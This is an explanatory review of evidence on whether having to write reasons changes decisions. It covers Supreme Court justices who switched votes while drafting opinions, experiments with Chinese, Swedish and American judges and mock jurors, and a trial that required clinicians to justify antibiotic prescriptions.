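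On July 5, 1984, the U.S. Supreme Court put off its decision and ordered the parties to return and argue whether the 1976 ruling should stand at all. It heard the second argument in October and announced its decision in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* in February 1985. Blackmun wrote for a new 5–4 majority that overturned the 1976 ruling. He explained that courts had found no workable way to tell traditional functions from other ones.

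This explanation makes it plausible that drafting the opinion changed Blackmun's vote. To rule for the transit authority, he would have needed a test that counted running buses as a traditional function. Such a test would have been hard to write, and hard to keep to when a later case concerned an airport or a telephone system. Yet he had doubted the 1976 ruling from the start, and *Time* noted that he had already sided against states that tried to use it. His views may have been changing gradually for eight years before *Garcia*, and the assignment may only have sped up the final change.

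### Further study or further writing?

Justices assigned to write opinions had been changing sides long before that. Murphy wrote in *Marshaling the Court* (1962) that there were "countless instances" on record of justices who took on an opinion and then reported that the conference had been wrong. He describes three such cases, which had very different outcomes.

In 1922 the justices voted 5–3 to uphold a federal law on trading in grain futures as a regulation of interstate commerce. Chief Justice William Howard Taft then told his colleagues that a close examination of "the case, the law and the record" had convinced him that the law was invalid. Three days later the Court struck it down, and no justice defended it. Taft's reasons may have been very good, but he also prized what he called teamwork, and his colleagues may have gone along partly for that reason.

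In 1945 Hugo Black was to write an opinion upholding the convictions of employers and union officials for conspiring to raise prices and wages in the lumber business around San Francisco. He circulated one that reversed them instead, because he had found that the trial judge gave the jury the wrong instructions. His colleagues were not convinced at first. The Court heard the case twice more and reversed the convictions, 5–3, in 1947.

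*Cramer v. United States* was an appeal by a man convicted of treason for helping a Nazi saboteur. In March 1944 all the justices voted to overturn the conviction, and Justice Black was to write the opinion. Two weeks later he reported that he had been unable to write it, because the record had persuaded him that Cramer's trial was completely fair. Robert Jackson eventually wrote the opinion, and the Court overturned the conviction 5–4, with Black in dissent. Having to justify the decision in writing changed Black's vote but not the outcome.

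Taft and Black both attributed their changes of mind to study. If they were right, the writing itself may have mattered less than requiring one judge to master the case. A judge told to study the record and report orally might have found the same faulty jury instructions. But a judge with no opinion to write has less reason to read a trial record that closely, so the duty to justify is partly responsible for the reading.

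### Drafts that lost a reader

In most documented reversals, a colleague was unhappy with a draft that its author found satisfactory. Percival (1993), in *Environmental Law in the Supreme Court*, examined Justice Thurgood Marshall's papers and found four environmental cases whose results changed after the conference vote.

| Case | Conference vote | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fri v. Sierra Club* (1973) | 5–3 that the Clean Air Act did not require a program to protect air already cleaner than national standards | Marshall left the majority after Potter Stewart circulated its opinion | 4–4, which left in place a lower court's order to create the program |
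| *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983) | 6–3 against California's moratorium on new nuclear plants | Byron White, the assigned author, changed his mind | Moratorium upheld |
| *Ruckelshaus v. Sierra Club* (1983) | 5–4 that an environmental group could recover legal fees in a case it had lost | Chief Justice Warren Burger left the majority after reading the draft dissent | 5–4 against the fees |
| *Midlantic National Bank* (1986) | 5–4 that states could not make bankruptcy trustees clean up contaminated property before abandoning it | John Paul Stevens left the majority after reading its draft opinion | 5–4 for the states |

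In *Midlantic*, Stevens changed his vote because he thought the reason given in the draft opinion was too general. He had at first seen the case as "a fight over dollars". Rehnquist then wrote in the draft that a trustee's power to abandon property was not subject to any general requirement to obey state regulations, and three justices quickly joined it. Stevens objected that a state may forbid truck drivers to abandon their vehicles in Central Park. If the Court had only announced who won, he would have had no such statement to object to.

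In *Fri*, one of Marshall's clerks noticed that the legislative history in Stewart's draft seemed to support the other side. Marshall had already been thinking of changing his vote, and he did so a few days later, while calling the draft "persuasive". The drafts had changed the outcome. The justices were now evenly divided, so the Court published only one sentence, which said that the lower court's judgment stood and gave no reasons.

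Burger's switch had less to do with whether the opinion was coherent. He worried that companies might have to pay the legal fees of groups that had sued them and lost, and Stevens rewrote the draft to rule this out. But Burger had decided to teach Congress a lesson about vague statutes, and he switched his vote anyway. Rehnquist turned his dissent into the majority opinion so hurriedly that he left in a footnote attacking "the Court" for its radical departure from tradition.

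In *Ruckelshaus* and *Midlantic*, the justices had written acceptable opinions for both results, and a dissent became the law when one justice switched sides. These cases show that written reasons can shift votes, but not that a result failed because nobody could justify it.

*Pacific Gas* was the only case in which the assigned author changed his mind. A week after receiving the assignment, White told Burger that his vote had not been "all that firm" and that he had been changing his mind ever since. A month later he circulated a memorandum arguing that California had acted for economic reasons and so had not intruded on federal control of nuclear safety. Writing the memorandum may not have caused White's change of mind, since he had reported it a month earlier, but the other five members of the original majority all joined what he wrote.

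White also wrote an opinion that he only half believed. In a 1984 case about exemptions from limits on toxic water pollution, he couldn't decide at conference, voted with some doubt a week later, and was assigned the opinion because his vote decided the case. Marshall answered his draft with a dissent. White told Marshall that the dissent was very good, that they hardly differed in principle, and that administrative law would be much the same whichever way the case came out. He still kept to his result. The reasons could have supported either outcome, and having to write them down didn't change anyone's mind.

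Sometimes the judges in a majority agree on the result but not on the reason for it. In 1977 five justices wanted to reverse a ruling that had stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to save a small endangered fish called the snail darter, and all of them but Blackmun wanted to do so without hearing argument. Rehnquist drafted an opinion on one ground, Lewis Powell preferred a second and Burger suggested a third. William Brennan, who opposed them, wrote that all this writing proved the case needed a proper hearing. The Court held one and then voted 6–3 to uphold the ruling, with Burger and White changing sides. The justices had received new briefs and heard oral argument by then, so the failure to agree on an opinion may only have delayed the decision long enough for something else to change their votes.

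### Explanations that compete with drafting

Persuasion by colleagues, bargaining, further reading and the passage of time could each explain some of these changes. Time alone is a weak explanation for Black's reversal in *Cramer*, which took only two weeks, but a stronger one for Blackmun's in *Garcia*.

Persuasion and bargaining are harder to separate from the duty to justify, because the justices persuade and bargain largely through drafts. Jackson once said from the bench that he sometimes abandoned his conference vote because the majority's reasons didn't satisfy him. Percival reports that some justices said conference discussions had become much shorter, and thinks written comments on drafts now matter more. Without opinions to write, the justices would have had fewer chances to change each other's minds.

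Bargaining depends on written reasons even more directly. Wald described would-be dissenters who accept a result they dislike, provided the court avoids a rationale they dislike more. Nobody would make that trade if the rationale did not bind later cases. So a judge's vote can change because of how a reason would bind later cases, even when the judge thinks the reasoning is legally sound. This is a constraint, but it is quite different from a judge discovering while writing that a ruling cannot be defended.

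### Counting the changed votes

Political scientists call changes between the conference and the final decision "fluidity". Howard (1968), in *On the Fluidity of Judicial Choice*, argued that such changes were a problem for almost every student of the courts. His boldest claim was that "hardly any major decision" of the 1940s was announced without significant earlier changes of vote and language (quoted in Epstein and Knight, 1995, *Documenting Strategic Interaction on the U.S. Supreme Court*). He based this claim on a small number of important cases.

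Saul Brenner later found that justices on the Court of Chief Justice Fred Vinson, from 1946 to 1953, kept to their conference votes 86 percent of the time, and 91 percent of the time in major cases. The conference minority became the majority in 8.6 percent of cases. Epstein and Knight add that Brenner found much the same for the later years of the Court under Earl Warren. Brenner's findings are closer to Howard's than they look, because if 14 percent of votes change on a court of nine, more than one justice switches in the average case, even though the outcome usually stays the same.

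Most justices who change their votes after conference join the majority. Brenner, Caporale and Winter (1996), in *Fluidity and Coalition Sizes on the Supreme Court*, found that members of the conference majority tended to keep their votes and that switching tended to enlarge majorities and produce unanimous decisions. *Inside the Taft Court*, a study of the justices' own voting records from the 1920s, found the same movement from dissent to majority. Cushman (2016), in *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court*, examined sixty-two major decisions from 1934 to 1936 and found frequent changes, which he attributes largely to a custom that the losers at conference should give way. Justices who gave way out of courtesy did not change their votes because of anything they discovered by writing. James McReynolds and Pierce Butler, supposedly the most stubborn conservatives on the bench, gave way most often.

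Maltzman and Wahlbeck (1996), in *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court*, tested four explanations for why justices switched their votes in the years 1969 to 1985. Justices might switch to get a legal rule closer to the one they wanted, because they were unsure about the issues, because a chief justice wanted to protect his prerogatives, or because of other pressures within the institution. A statistical model of who switched mainly supported the first explanation, that justices were pursuing their preferred rule. Uncertainty, the closest of the four to a justice finding that an argument doesn't hold up when written out, explained only limited instances.

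That result counts against the idea that most changed votes come from honest discovery. It is weaker evidence about opinion authors, who are a small minority of those voting. And a justice who wants a different rule often learns from the draft what rule the majority is about to adopt, as Stevens did.

Brenner's 8.6 percent is a rough ceiling on how often drafting reversed the conference result in the Vinson years, because it counts reversals from every cause, and bargaining and persuasion must have caused some of them. Percival's cases suggest a lower figure for authors who changed their minds on their own. White alone took part in 86 environmental cases that the Court decided with written opinions between 1970 and 1991, and Percival describes one in which the assigned author changed the outcome. But Percival was selecting highlights and may have left out others.

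The first votes in these counts may not reflect what the judges thought. Epstein and Knight report that Burger occasionally voted with a majority he disagreed with so that he could choose who wrote the opinion. If he later voted the other way, the records would suggest that he had changed his mind when he hadn't.

The Supreme Court is also an unusual place to measure the effect, because it chooses its cases and tends to take those on which lower courts have disagreed. Such cases often have respectable arguments on both sides. An ordinary appeal court hears more cases that the law clearly settles. A judge there who wants the wrong result might more often struggle to justify it in writing, or might not want that result to begin with.

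### The drafts that caused no trouble

People remember and preserve the reversals, while cases in which a justice wrote the opinion without changing sides go unreported. Kennedy's memo survived because Blackmun kept more than half a million documents, and it made the news because it was a surprise. *Behind the Velvet Curtain* (Black and Johnson, 2019) retells a more recent story, in which a journalist citing two unnamed sources reported that Chief Justice John Roberts had changed sides after the conference on the 2012 health care case.

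Opinions that are easy to write leave little in the court's files, whether or not their reasoning is good. In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to reasonable agency interpretations of ambiguous statutes, which transformed American administrative law. Justice Stevens circulated his draft on June 11, and every participating justice had joined it by June 18. Percival found no written comment suggesting that any of them realized how much they were changing the law.

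The missing cases matter most for the sceptics' argument. Suppose that for every judge who abandons a ruling they can't justify, twenty others write smooth opinions for rulings they reached out of prejudice or haste. The first judge describes the experience at a conference or in a law review, while the other twenty report nothing and may not realise what drove their rulings. Some cases where having to write did constrain a judge also go unrecorded, because a draft abandoned before anyone else sees it may leave no trace, and a judge who expects trouble justifying a ruling may never start drafting it.

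*Lee v. Weisman* is good evidence that a judge can change the result of a case while writing the opinion, and Wald's testimony makes it unlikely that Kennedy was the only judge to do so. But court records never show how the same judge would have decided the same case without having to write an opinion, so we can't tell whether Kennedy would have reached the same answer after a few months of just thinking about it.

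## Experiments that required people to write reasons

An experimenter can give the same case to two groups of judges and ask only one group to write reasons, a comparison that court records lack. In September 2016, the legal scholar Zhuang Liu did this with 145 serving Chinese judges who were attending short courses at a judges' college in Hangzhou (Liu 2016, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*). Liu adapted the case from several real ones. Two men smash the windows of a woman's car as she leaves her garage, take a handbag containing 80,360 yuan, and flee on a third man's motorcycle. She chases them in her car and knocks them down, and one of them dies. The judges had to decide whether she acted in legitimate self-defense, which meant an acquittal, or in excessive self-defense, a form of manslaughter. They then chose a sentence.

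About half of the judges also read that the woman was a government official and that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribery, so it should not have affected this one.

Some judges in each half decided directly. Others first wrote down the legal and factual reasons that might support each of the two verdicts. The rest had to wait one minute before deciding and could reread the case in that time.

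| Procedure | Average sentence, no bribe | Average sentence, bribe | Convicted, no bribe | Convicted, bribe | Average confidence in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 55.6% | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 60.0% | 57.1% | 64.4% |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 47.6% | 61.9% | 65.7% |

The bribe almost tripled the average sentence when judges decided directly, an effect very unlikely to be due to chance, and raised it by about half when they wrote reasons first. But the evidence that writing reduced the bribe's effect is weak. If writing made no difference, chance would still produce a reduction this large 5% to 10% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. Each of the six groups contained only 20 to 27 judges.

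The bribe's effect on verdicts is even less clear. It raised the conviction rate by fifteen percentage points among judges who decided directly and lowered it by three among those who wrote first, but neither difference is statistically significant. The bribe seems to have worked mainly by lengthening sentences. If the averages count an acquittal as zero years, judges who decided directly and convicted gave about 2.9 years with the bribe and 1.3 without it.

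The one-minute wait reduced the gap in sentences about as much as writing did, though the statistical evidence was slightly weaker and the gap in convictions stayed at fourteen points. Judges who had to wait spent 78 seconds longer on the case than those who decided directly, and judges who had to write spent 116 seconds longer. Liu cautiously infers that writing works by making judges deliberate. If so, a court could get much of the benefit by telling judges to slow down, without requiring them to justify their decisions.

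Liu also suggests that the fall in confidence shows a conflict between the judges' intuitions and their reasoning. That seems plausible, but listing the arguments for the other verdict could by itself have made the judges less sure.

### The theft case

Writing might have reduced the gap by making judges less responsive to all facts, including those that should matter. Liu therefore gave the same judges a second case as a placebo test. A waiter whose employer had not paid him for three months stole 23,172 yuan from his sleeping co-workers. Some judges also read that he had recently left prison after a conviction for theft, which Chinese law treats as a ground for a longer sentence. This record added about a year to the sentence whether judges decided directly (1.05 years), wrote reasons first (1.01) or waited (0.85), so writing had not stopped them from using a relevant fact.

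However, the two writing tasks differed. In the robbery case, the judges wrote reasons for both verdicts. In the theft case, they wrote only why the sentence they planned to give was appropriate. Writing may have failed to change these sentences because the task required the judges to defend them, not question them. Consistent with this, confidence rose from 69.8 to 76.3 percent among those who wrote, although the increase was only marginally significant. Liu argues instead that the case involved no improper emotion, so the judges had nothing to correct. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it changed both the case and the task.

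All these figures come from Liu's dissertation. The published article, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), reports that judges who wrote first were "significantly less affected" by the prejudicial information, but the dissertation's marginal result doesn't support wording that strong. The article also reports a similar effect from a forced pause. Its third study is an experiment on delegating the writing, which made bias worse, rather than the theft case.

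Liu's robbery experiment tests only part of what judges mean by "it won't write". The judges wrote something for each verdict and could then choose either, so a lack of reasons could not rule out a verdict. In terms of the theory of rationalization, both options remained available, but the judges may have changed which one they preferred. The experiment is good but limited evidence that writing can change a decision through deliberation, and it doesn't show that a judge who still wanted the harsh sentence would have been unable to defend it.

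### Writing before or after the decision

In an earlier experiment in May 2016, Liu had every judge write reasons and varied only the order. In the case, a poor man is taking his pregnant wife, whose waters have broken, to the hospital by motorcycle when he hits someone. The victim spends 56 days in the hospital and loses a great deal of income. The law requires the rider to pay in full, but he cannot easily afford it, and the judge may be tempted to reduce the amount.

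Of the 44 judges who decided before writing their reasons, 14 awarded full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 who wrote first. The average award was 138,402 yuan in the first group and 183,490 yuan in the second. The difference in verdicts would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand, so this is stronger evidence than the robbery case, even though the change in procedure was very small.

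The decision-first judges chose an award on one page of a website and gave reasons on the next. They may not have known when they chose that they would have to justify the choice. A judge in an ordinary case knows this from the start, and can also change the result if they can't justify it in the opinion. Ordinary judging therefore falls somewhere between Liu's two conditions, and a judge who decides before writing may still be influenced by knowing they will have to write an opinion.

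The decision-first judges were also more confident, at 69 percent compared with 56 percent. Liu thinks they persuaded themselves by writing a defense of a choice they had already made. If this also happens in courts, requiring judges to give reasons only after they decide could make them more confident in their wrong decisions.

Liu calls full compensation the "law-abiding" result, and it is closer to the rule. Whether it is also better depends on whether one agrees with the rule, which applies regardless of the rider's ability to pay. The experiment shows that writing reasons first made judges rely less on sympathy, which was not obviously a bad basis for deciding this case.

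The effect may not depend on writing. Liu asked some judges to define a difficult legal term, unrelated to the case, before deciding a dispute about money. Their awards averaged 28,250 yuan, compared with 20,270 for the other judges, a difference just short of statistical significance. In another case, a kidnapped businessman had killed an innocent person to save himself and his nephew. When Liu put the arguments into more formal legal language without adding information, acquittals rose from 12 of 39 to 24 of 43. Neither group wrote reasons before deciding. Perhaps any reminder that they are doing law, including writing an opinion, makes judges decide more like lawyers.

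A Swedish experiment used nearly the same instruction as Liu's robbery case and found a much smaller effect. For *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (2018), Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues sent questionnaires to professional judges and to lay judges, who are ordinary citizens sitting in the municipal courts. The case concerned an assault outside a cinema in Malmö. One witness had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences, and the judges had to say how much this damaged his credibility. About half of the questionnaires first asked for reasons why the conviction would matter and reasons why it would not.

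Among the 239 professional judges who replied, 76 percent of those who answered directly and 79 percent of those who wrote reasons first thought the conviction irrelevant. Seven of those who answered directly thought it clearly or strongly counted against the witness, while none of those who wrote reasons did. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87 percent probability that writing reduced the weight professional judges gave to the conviction, and they consider this weak evidence of an effect. The 372 lay judges gave the conviction more weight than the professionals did, so there was more for writing to correct, but 63 percent of those who answered directly and 61 percent of those who wrote reasons thought it irrelevant.

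Most of the professional judges gave the conviction no weight to begin with, which left little room for improvement. The two groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to writing. The results include only 96 professional judges from the writing group, compared with 143 from the other, and Zenker and colleagues excluded anyone who had skipped the reasons. Judges who were busy or disliked explaining themselves may have dropped out of the writing group but stayed in the other.

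### Jurors who must explain a verdict

American juries usually announce who won and give no reasons. In Spain, the judge gives jurors a list of yes-or-no questions about the facts, and for each answer they must briefly state their reasons and the evidence they relied on. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025) describes two experiments on whether such procedures change verdicts. Both used a defamation case in which the plaintiff's race or ethnicity varied.

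In the first experiment, 267 mock jurors read a summary of the case. Some gave a general verdict, which names the winner, and others gave a special verdict, which answers factual questions from which a judge would work out the result. Two further groups gave general verdicts with reasons. Jurors given the general verdict form found for the plaintiff more often than jurors given the special form. In the second experiment, 292 mock jurors heard a trial and deliberated in groups. Verdicts for the plaintiff were again more common with the general form, this time compared with a special form that also required reasons.

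The form in the second experiment combined reasons with factual questions, so its result is not clear evidence for a duty to justify. The questions alone had already made a difference in the first experiment, and they may account for much of the effect in the second. A plaintiff who must win on each of several questions has more chances to lose than one who only has to seem right overall. *Diverging Decisions?* reviews a 1990 experiment by Wiggins and Breckler in which special verdicts left decisions about liability much the same but raised the compensation. The effect of such forms probably depends on the case.

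The same review gives a reason to doubt that people who write their reasons first always decide afterward. Carlson and Russo found in 2001 that mock jurors who had begun to favor one side interpreted new evidence to suit that side, even after a warning not to. A juror who writes the reasons before announcing a verdict can therefore have a preferred verdict in mind throughout. This is less of a problem with Liu's robbery case, where judges had to argue for both outcomes, than with a form that asks for reasons in general.

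### Party loyalty and other biases

American officials who write major regulations have to give reasons for them and estimate their costs and benefits in numbers. *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (Chen and Libgober, 2023) tested simple versions of both requirements on a nationally representative sample of Americans. Some participants gave reasons, some did a cost-benefit analysis, and some did both.

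Giving reasons had almost no effect on party bias, the tendency to judge a policy by which party proposed it. Cost-benefit analysis reduced this bias by lowering support for policies from the participant's own party, though the benefit seemed to come from attempting the analysis and not from getting it right. Giving reasons worked better against scope insensitivity, the tendency to pay too little attention to the size of costs and benefits. People also take more risks when the same options are presented as losses instead of gains. Cost-benefit analysis did little to reduce this framing effect unless people also gave reasons.

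Chen and Libgober suggest that a procedure works only if it interrupts the thinking that produces the bias. Party loyalty affects how people assess the evidence, and someone who already finds the evidence for their party's policy convincing will have no trouble writing that down. A bias that comes from a quick emotional reaction may be easier to disrupt, because the reaction doesn't give the person an argument to write down. This would explain why writing seemed to help with Liu's corrupt official but not with party loyalty, though Chen and Libgober proposed the explanation after seeing their results.

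The participants in these experiments were also ordinary citizens doing a brief task. An official who writes a rule may spend months on it and expects a court to examine the reasons. Writing therefore has more opportunity to change the official's mind, but a loyal official also has more time to find a good argument for the party's position.

### When the rule seems unfair

A bribe from another case is an easy test of whether people follow the law, because nearly everyone agrees that it should not count. Judges more often complain about cases where the rule conflicts with fairness. Suppose a statute requires two witnesses to a will, but a dying woman could find only one, and nobody doubts that the will is genuine. A judge who has to give reasons might enforce the statute because that opinion would be easy to write, or might use the opinion to explain why this will deserves an exception.

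In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) report four experiments on such conflicts, with hypotheses and methods registered in advance. They tested whether having to give reasons makes people less inclined to depart from the formal rule. The usual expectation is that it does.

Katz and Zamir also tested whether people would excuse a missing witness in an ordinary case, where nothing made the rule unfair, if a court had earlier made an exception for the dying woman. They then tested whether people would be less willing to make an exception for the dying woman if a court had earlier applied the rule in an ordinary case. In both situations, they examined whether giving reasons changed the influence of the earlier decision. This comes closer than any of the other experiments to testing the idea that a reason given in one case binds the next.

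Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, later compared people with AI models on similar tasks. They reported that requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models, "in contrast to humans". People's decisions evidently did change, but having to give reasons could have either held them to the rule, as is usually expected, or helped them justify an exception.

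In two related experiments, Katz (2025) varied which reasons were acceptable. The participants, 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, interpreted a legal rule in cases where one party might attract sympathy. Some had to focus on the plain meaning of the words, and others on what the legislature intended or what would be good policy. Sympathy had less influence on those who had to focus on plain meaning. One would expect this if reasons about purpose and policy are easier to adapt, since a sympathetic reader can usually think of a purpose that would help the party they feel sorry for.

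The instruction may instead have worked by drawing people's attention to the words and away from the parties. Katz found that it did not work by making the rule seem clearer or the decision more predictable. If plain meaning constrained people by leaving only one defensible result, one would expect them to find the rule clearer.

### Reasons that left out the cause

Experimenters who vary one fact at random can also check whether people mention it when it has influenced them. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, did this with American federal judges and an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. A lower court had convicted a general who supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether he was guilty of aiding the crimes if he had not directed his help specifically at them. The experimenters varied whether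 the precedent each judge read slightly favored or slightly disfavored the general, and whether his personal details, which had no legal relevance, made him sympathetic or unsympathetic.

The precedent had no detectable effect. The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but none mentioned the defendant's personal characteristics. A panel of law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

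This is a striking failure of faithfulness, but it is weaker evidence about whether writing reasons constrains decisions. All the judges had to write reasons, so the experiment can't show how large the effect of sympathy would have been if they hadn't. As Liu points out, they also wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict, when it was too late to revise it. Spamann and Klöhn divided only 32 judges among four conditions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

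In a later study, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case. They found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law influenced decisions. Sympathy may matter only in some cases, or the earlier result may have been partly due to chance.

Chinese judges who decided the war crimes appeal appeared to do the opposite of the American judges. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions, except a few that it selects and edits. In surveys, most Chinese judges say that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their decisions. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, tested this on 48 judges by giving some of them a precedent so similar to the appeal that following it meant acquittal. The precedent was the tribunal's real decision in the same case, with the names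 and some facts changed.

Six of the ten judges who read the strong precedent (60 percent) reversed the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 percent of those who read one of two weaker precedents. On average, the judges spent 2.9 minutes on their precedent and less than one minute on the statute, and most opened the precedent first. Only 14 of the 48 judges mentioned their precedent in their reasons, and six of those did so to reject it. When Liu and colleagues removed all 14 from the analysis, the effect of the strong precedent remained about the same.

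In both countries, the judges' written reasons reflected professional convention more than what had influenced their decisions, and the rules about acceptable reasons may be why. A Chinese judge who is persuaded by an earlier case can adopt its argument but has to leave out the source. American lawyers expect judges to discuss precedents, and the American judges discussed one that had apparently made no difference to their decisions.

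It is less certain that the precedent influenced the Chinese judges than that they left it out of their reasons. The crucial group had only ten judges, so a few different votes would have changed the result. Spamann (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, including China, and found no effect of precedent. If the Chinese judges were not following the precedent, they had no reason to mention it.

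One of the 48 judges wrote that the only legal question in the appeal did not need to be considered, and the answers of six others also seemed to ignore either the law or the agreed facts. An appeal court could hardly publish the first judge's answer, but the judge faced no consequences for it in the experiment. Short, anonymous reasons take very little effort to draft, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether a full opinion would have been harder to write.

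### How people find a usable reason

*Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) examined what Chinese judges wrote when an improper fact had influenced them. The judges interpreted vague standards to suit the result, argued that a law did or did not apply, and found or denied that one event had caused another. They also took different views of what someone could have foreseen and drew different conclusions from the same facts. These are all ordinary parts of legal reasoning, so a reader who saw only one of the opinions would have little reason to suspect bias, which is visible only when the groups are compared.

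Liu cites research by Michael Norton and colleagues (2004) as an exception to the finding that stating reasons reduces the influence of irrelevant factors. Participants chose between job or college applicants who differed in sex or race and had different strengths, such as better education or more experience. They tended to decide that whichever strength their preferred applicant had was more important. Each explanation was easy to give and respectable by itself, since either strength is a good reason to choose someone.

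Samuel Sommers and Norton later applied the idea to jury selection. American lawyers can remove some prospective jurors without explanation, but not because of race. If the other side objects, the lawyer must give a reason unrelated to race. In the experiment, students and practicing lawyers played a prosecutor who could remove one of two people. Each had something in his background that might worry a prosecutor, and the experimenters varied which one was Black. Participants were more likely to remove a person when he was Black, and they usually cited his background as the reason.

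The theory of rationalization predicts this result. Each prospective juror had a flaw that could be given as a reason for removal, so having to justify the choice ruled out neither option. The requirement might have worked if one of them had no such flaw. It might also work over many cases, by committing people to the reasons they gave earlier, but an experiment in which each person makes a single choice can't detect that effect.

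A decision-maker who had to say beforehand whether education or experience mattered more would also find this harder. An employer who ranks the criteria before seeing any names does not know which candidate each ranking would favor. Liu's procedure also put reasons first, but the judges already knew about the bribe when they wrote them.

### Who will read the reasons

The people in most of these experiments had little to fear from a reader. Liu tried to change that in a fourth test, about an insurance company that refused to pay after a man died in a heroic but reckless act. Some judges were told that law students at Peking University would read and discuss their decisions and reasons without knowing who had written them. Sixteen of the 25 judges in this group awarded full compensation, as did 18 of the 29 in the other group. Liu thinks the prospect of being read by students may have been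 too weak a threat. The students couldn't damage an anonymous judge's reputation or reverse the ruling.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability suggests that many audiences would not encourage self-criticism. An audience whose views are unknown does, as Tetlock had found, but only if people know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares more about how people reached a decision than about what they decided. People who learn about the audience only after making up their minds tend to defend themselves.

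An appeal judge writing on a new question for a divided profession meets most of these conditions, but an official whose minister has already announced the policy does not. Liu's judges who decided first in the motorcycle case were like people who hear about the audience too late, and their higher confidence is roughly what one would expect from the review.

In a 1998 experiment by Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock, which Liu discusses, irrelevant anger had less influence on people who had to explain their decisions. The researchers attributed this to the feeling of being accountable, while Liu attributes it to deliberation. The robbery experiment supports Liu to some extent, because the judges in it did not expect anyone to hold them responsible for their reasons. Courts impose both accountability and deliberation, so it may not matter much to a defendant which one reduced the sentence. The difference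 would matter for a proposal to let judges write reasons that nobody else reads, because that would remove the accountability.

Judges also may not respond as other people do. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compares how 31 federal judges and 91 students from elite American law schools decided the same case. The judges' decisions varied with sympathy but not with the law, and the students' decisions showed the opposite pattern. The two groups also wrote different kinds of reasons. Results from mock jurors, job interviewers and survey participants may therefore overstate or understate how much having to write reasons would affect judges.

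### Judgments that got worse

Some experimental evidence suggests that explaining a judgment can make it worse. In a 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students tasted and rated several brands of strawberry jam. Students who only did this agreed fairly well with a panel of experts, but those who first analyzed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam agreed much less. People probably write down what is easy to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam is, and then adjust their opinion to fit what they have written.

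Liu acknowledges this research and a later finding that deliberation can harm aesthetic judgments, but considers them not directly relevant because judging is usually an analytical task. That seems right for deciding whether a bribe bears on self-defense, but less so for choosing between one year in prison and two or deciding how much a broken leg is worth, where the law gives the judge a range and few instructions for picking a point within it.

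Wilson and Schooler had experts' ratings for comparison, so they could say that the participants' ratings got worse. Nobody has an expert panel's answer for the correct sentence in the robbery case. Liu relied instead on consistency, on the sound principle that judges should treat the woman alike whether or not the money was a bribe. But two groups of judges can be consistent and both be too lenient or too harsh. The average sentence without the bribe still differed by a third of a year from the average sentence that judges gave with the bribe after writing, and these figures don't show which was closer to what she deserved.

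## Hospitals, bail courts and appeals: duties to justify in practice

The judges in Liu's experiments spent a few minutes on invented cases. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker et al., 2016) tested a duty to justify on real decisions for eighteen months. Meeker and colleagues studied American clinicians who prescribed antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu. Viruses cause the vast majority of these infections, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. The researchers suspected that many clinicians knew this and prescribed anyway, often because they thought patients wanted a prescription.

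The trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to one or more of three interventions, or to none. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the intervention that required reasons. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections, an alert appeared with a short summary of the guideline against it and a box for typing a reason, with no ready-made reasons to choose from. The reason went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who canceled the order did not have to give a reason.

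The second intervention was an alert that listed other treatments but required no reason. The third was a regular email comparing clinicians with the 10% of their peers who prescribed least. For clinicians outside that 10%, the subject line was "You are not a top performer."

| Intervention | Prescribing rate at the start | Rate after 18 months | Extra fall compared with no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
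| None | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not statistically significant) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Unnecessary prescribing fell by 18 percentage points among clinicians who had to justify it and by 11 points among those who did not, so the requirement accounts for about seven points of the drop. That is still a large effect, since it prevented more than half of the unnecessary prescriptions that would otherwise have remained.

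All the clinicians had volunteered, taken a short course on the guidelines and agreed to let researchers see their prescribing, which may explain much of the fall in the comparison group. In a smaller pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the antibiotic prescribing rate for these infections fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent overall, and none of the three interventions had a significant effect. With so little unnecessary prescribing left, a duty to justify could hardly have reduced it much further.

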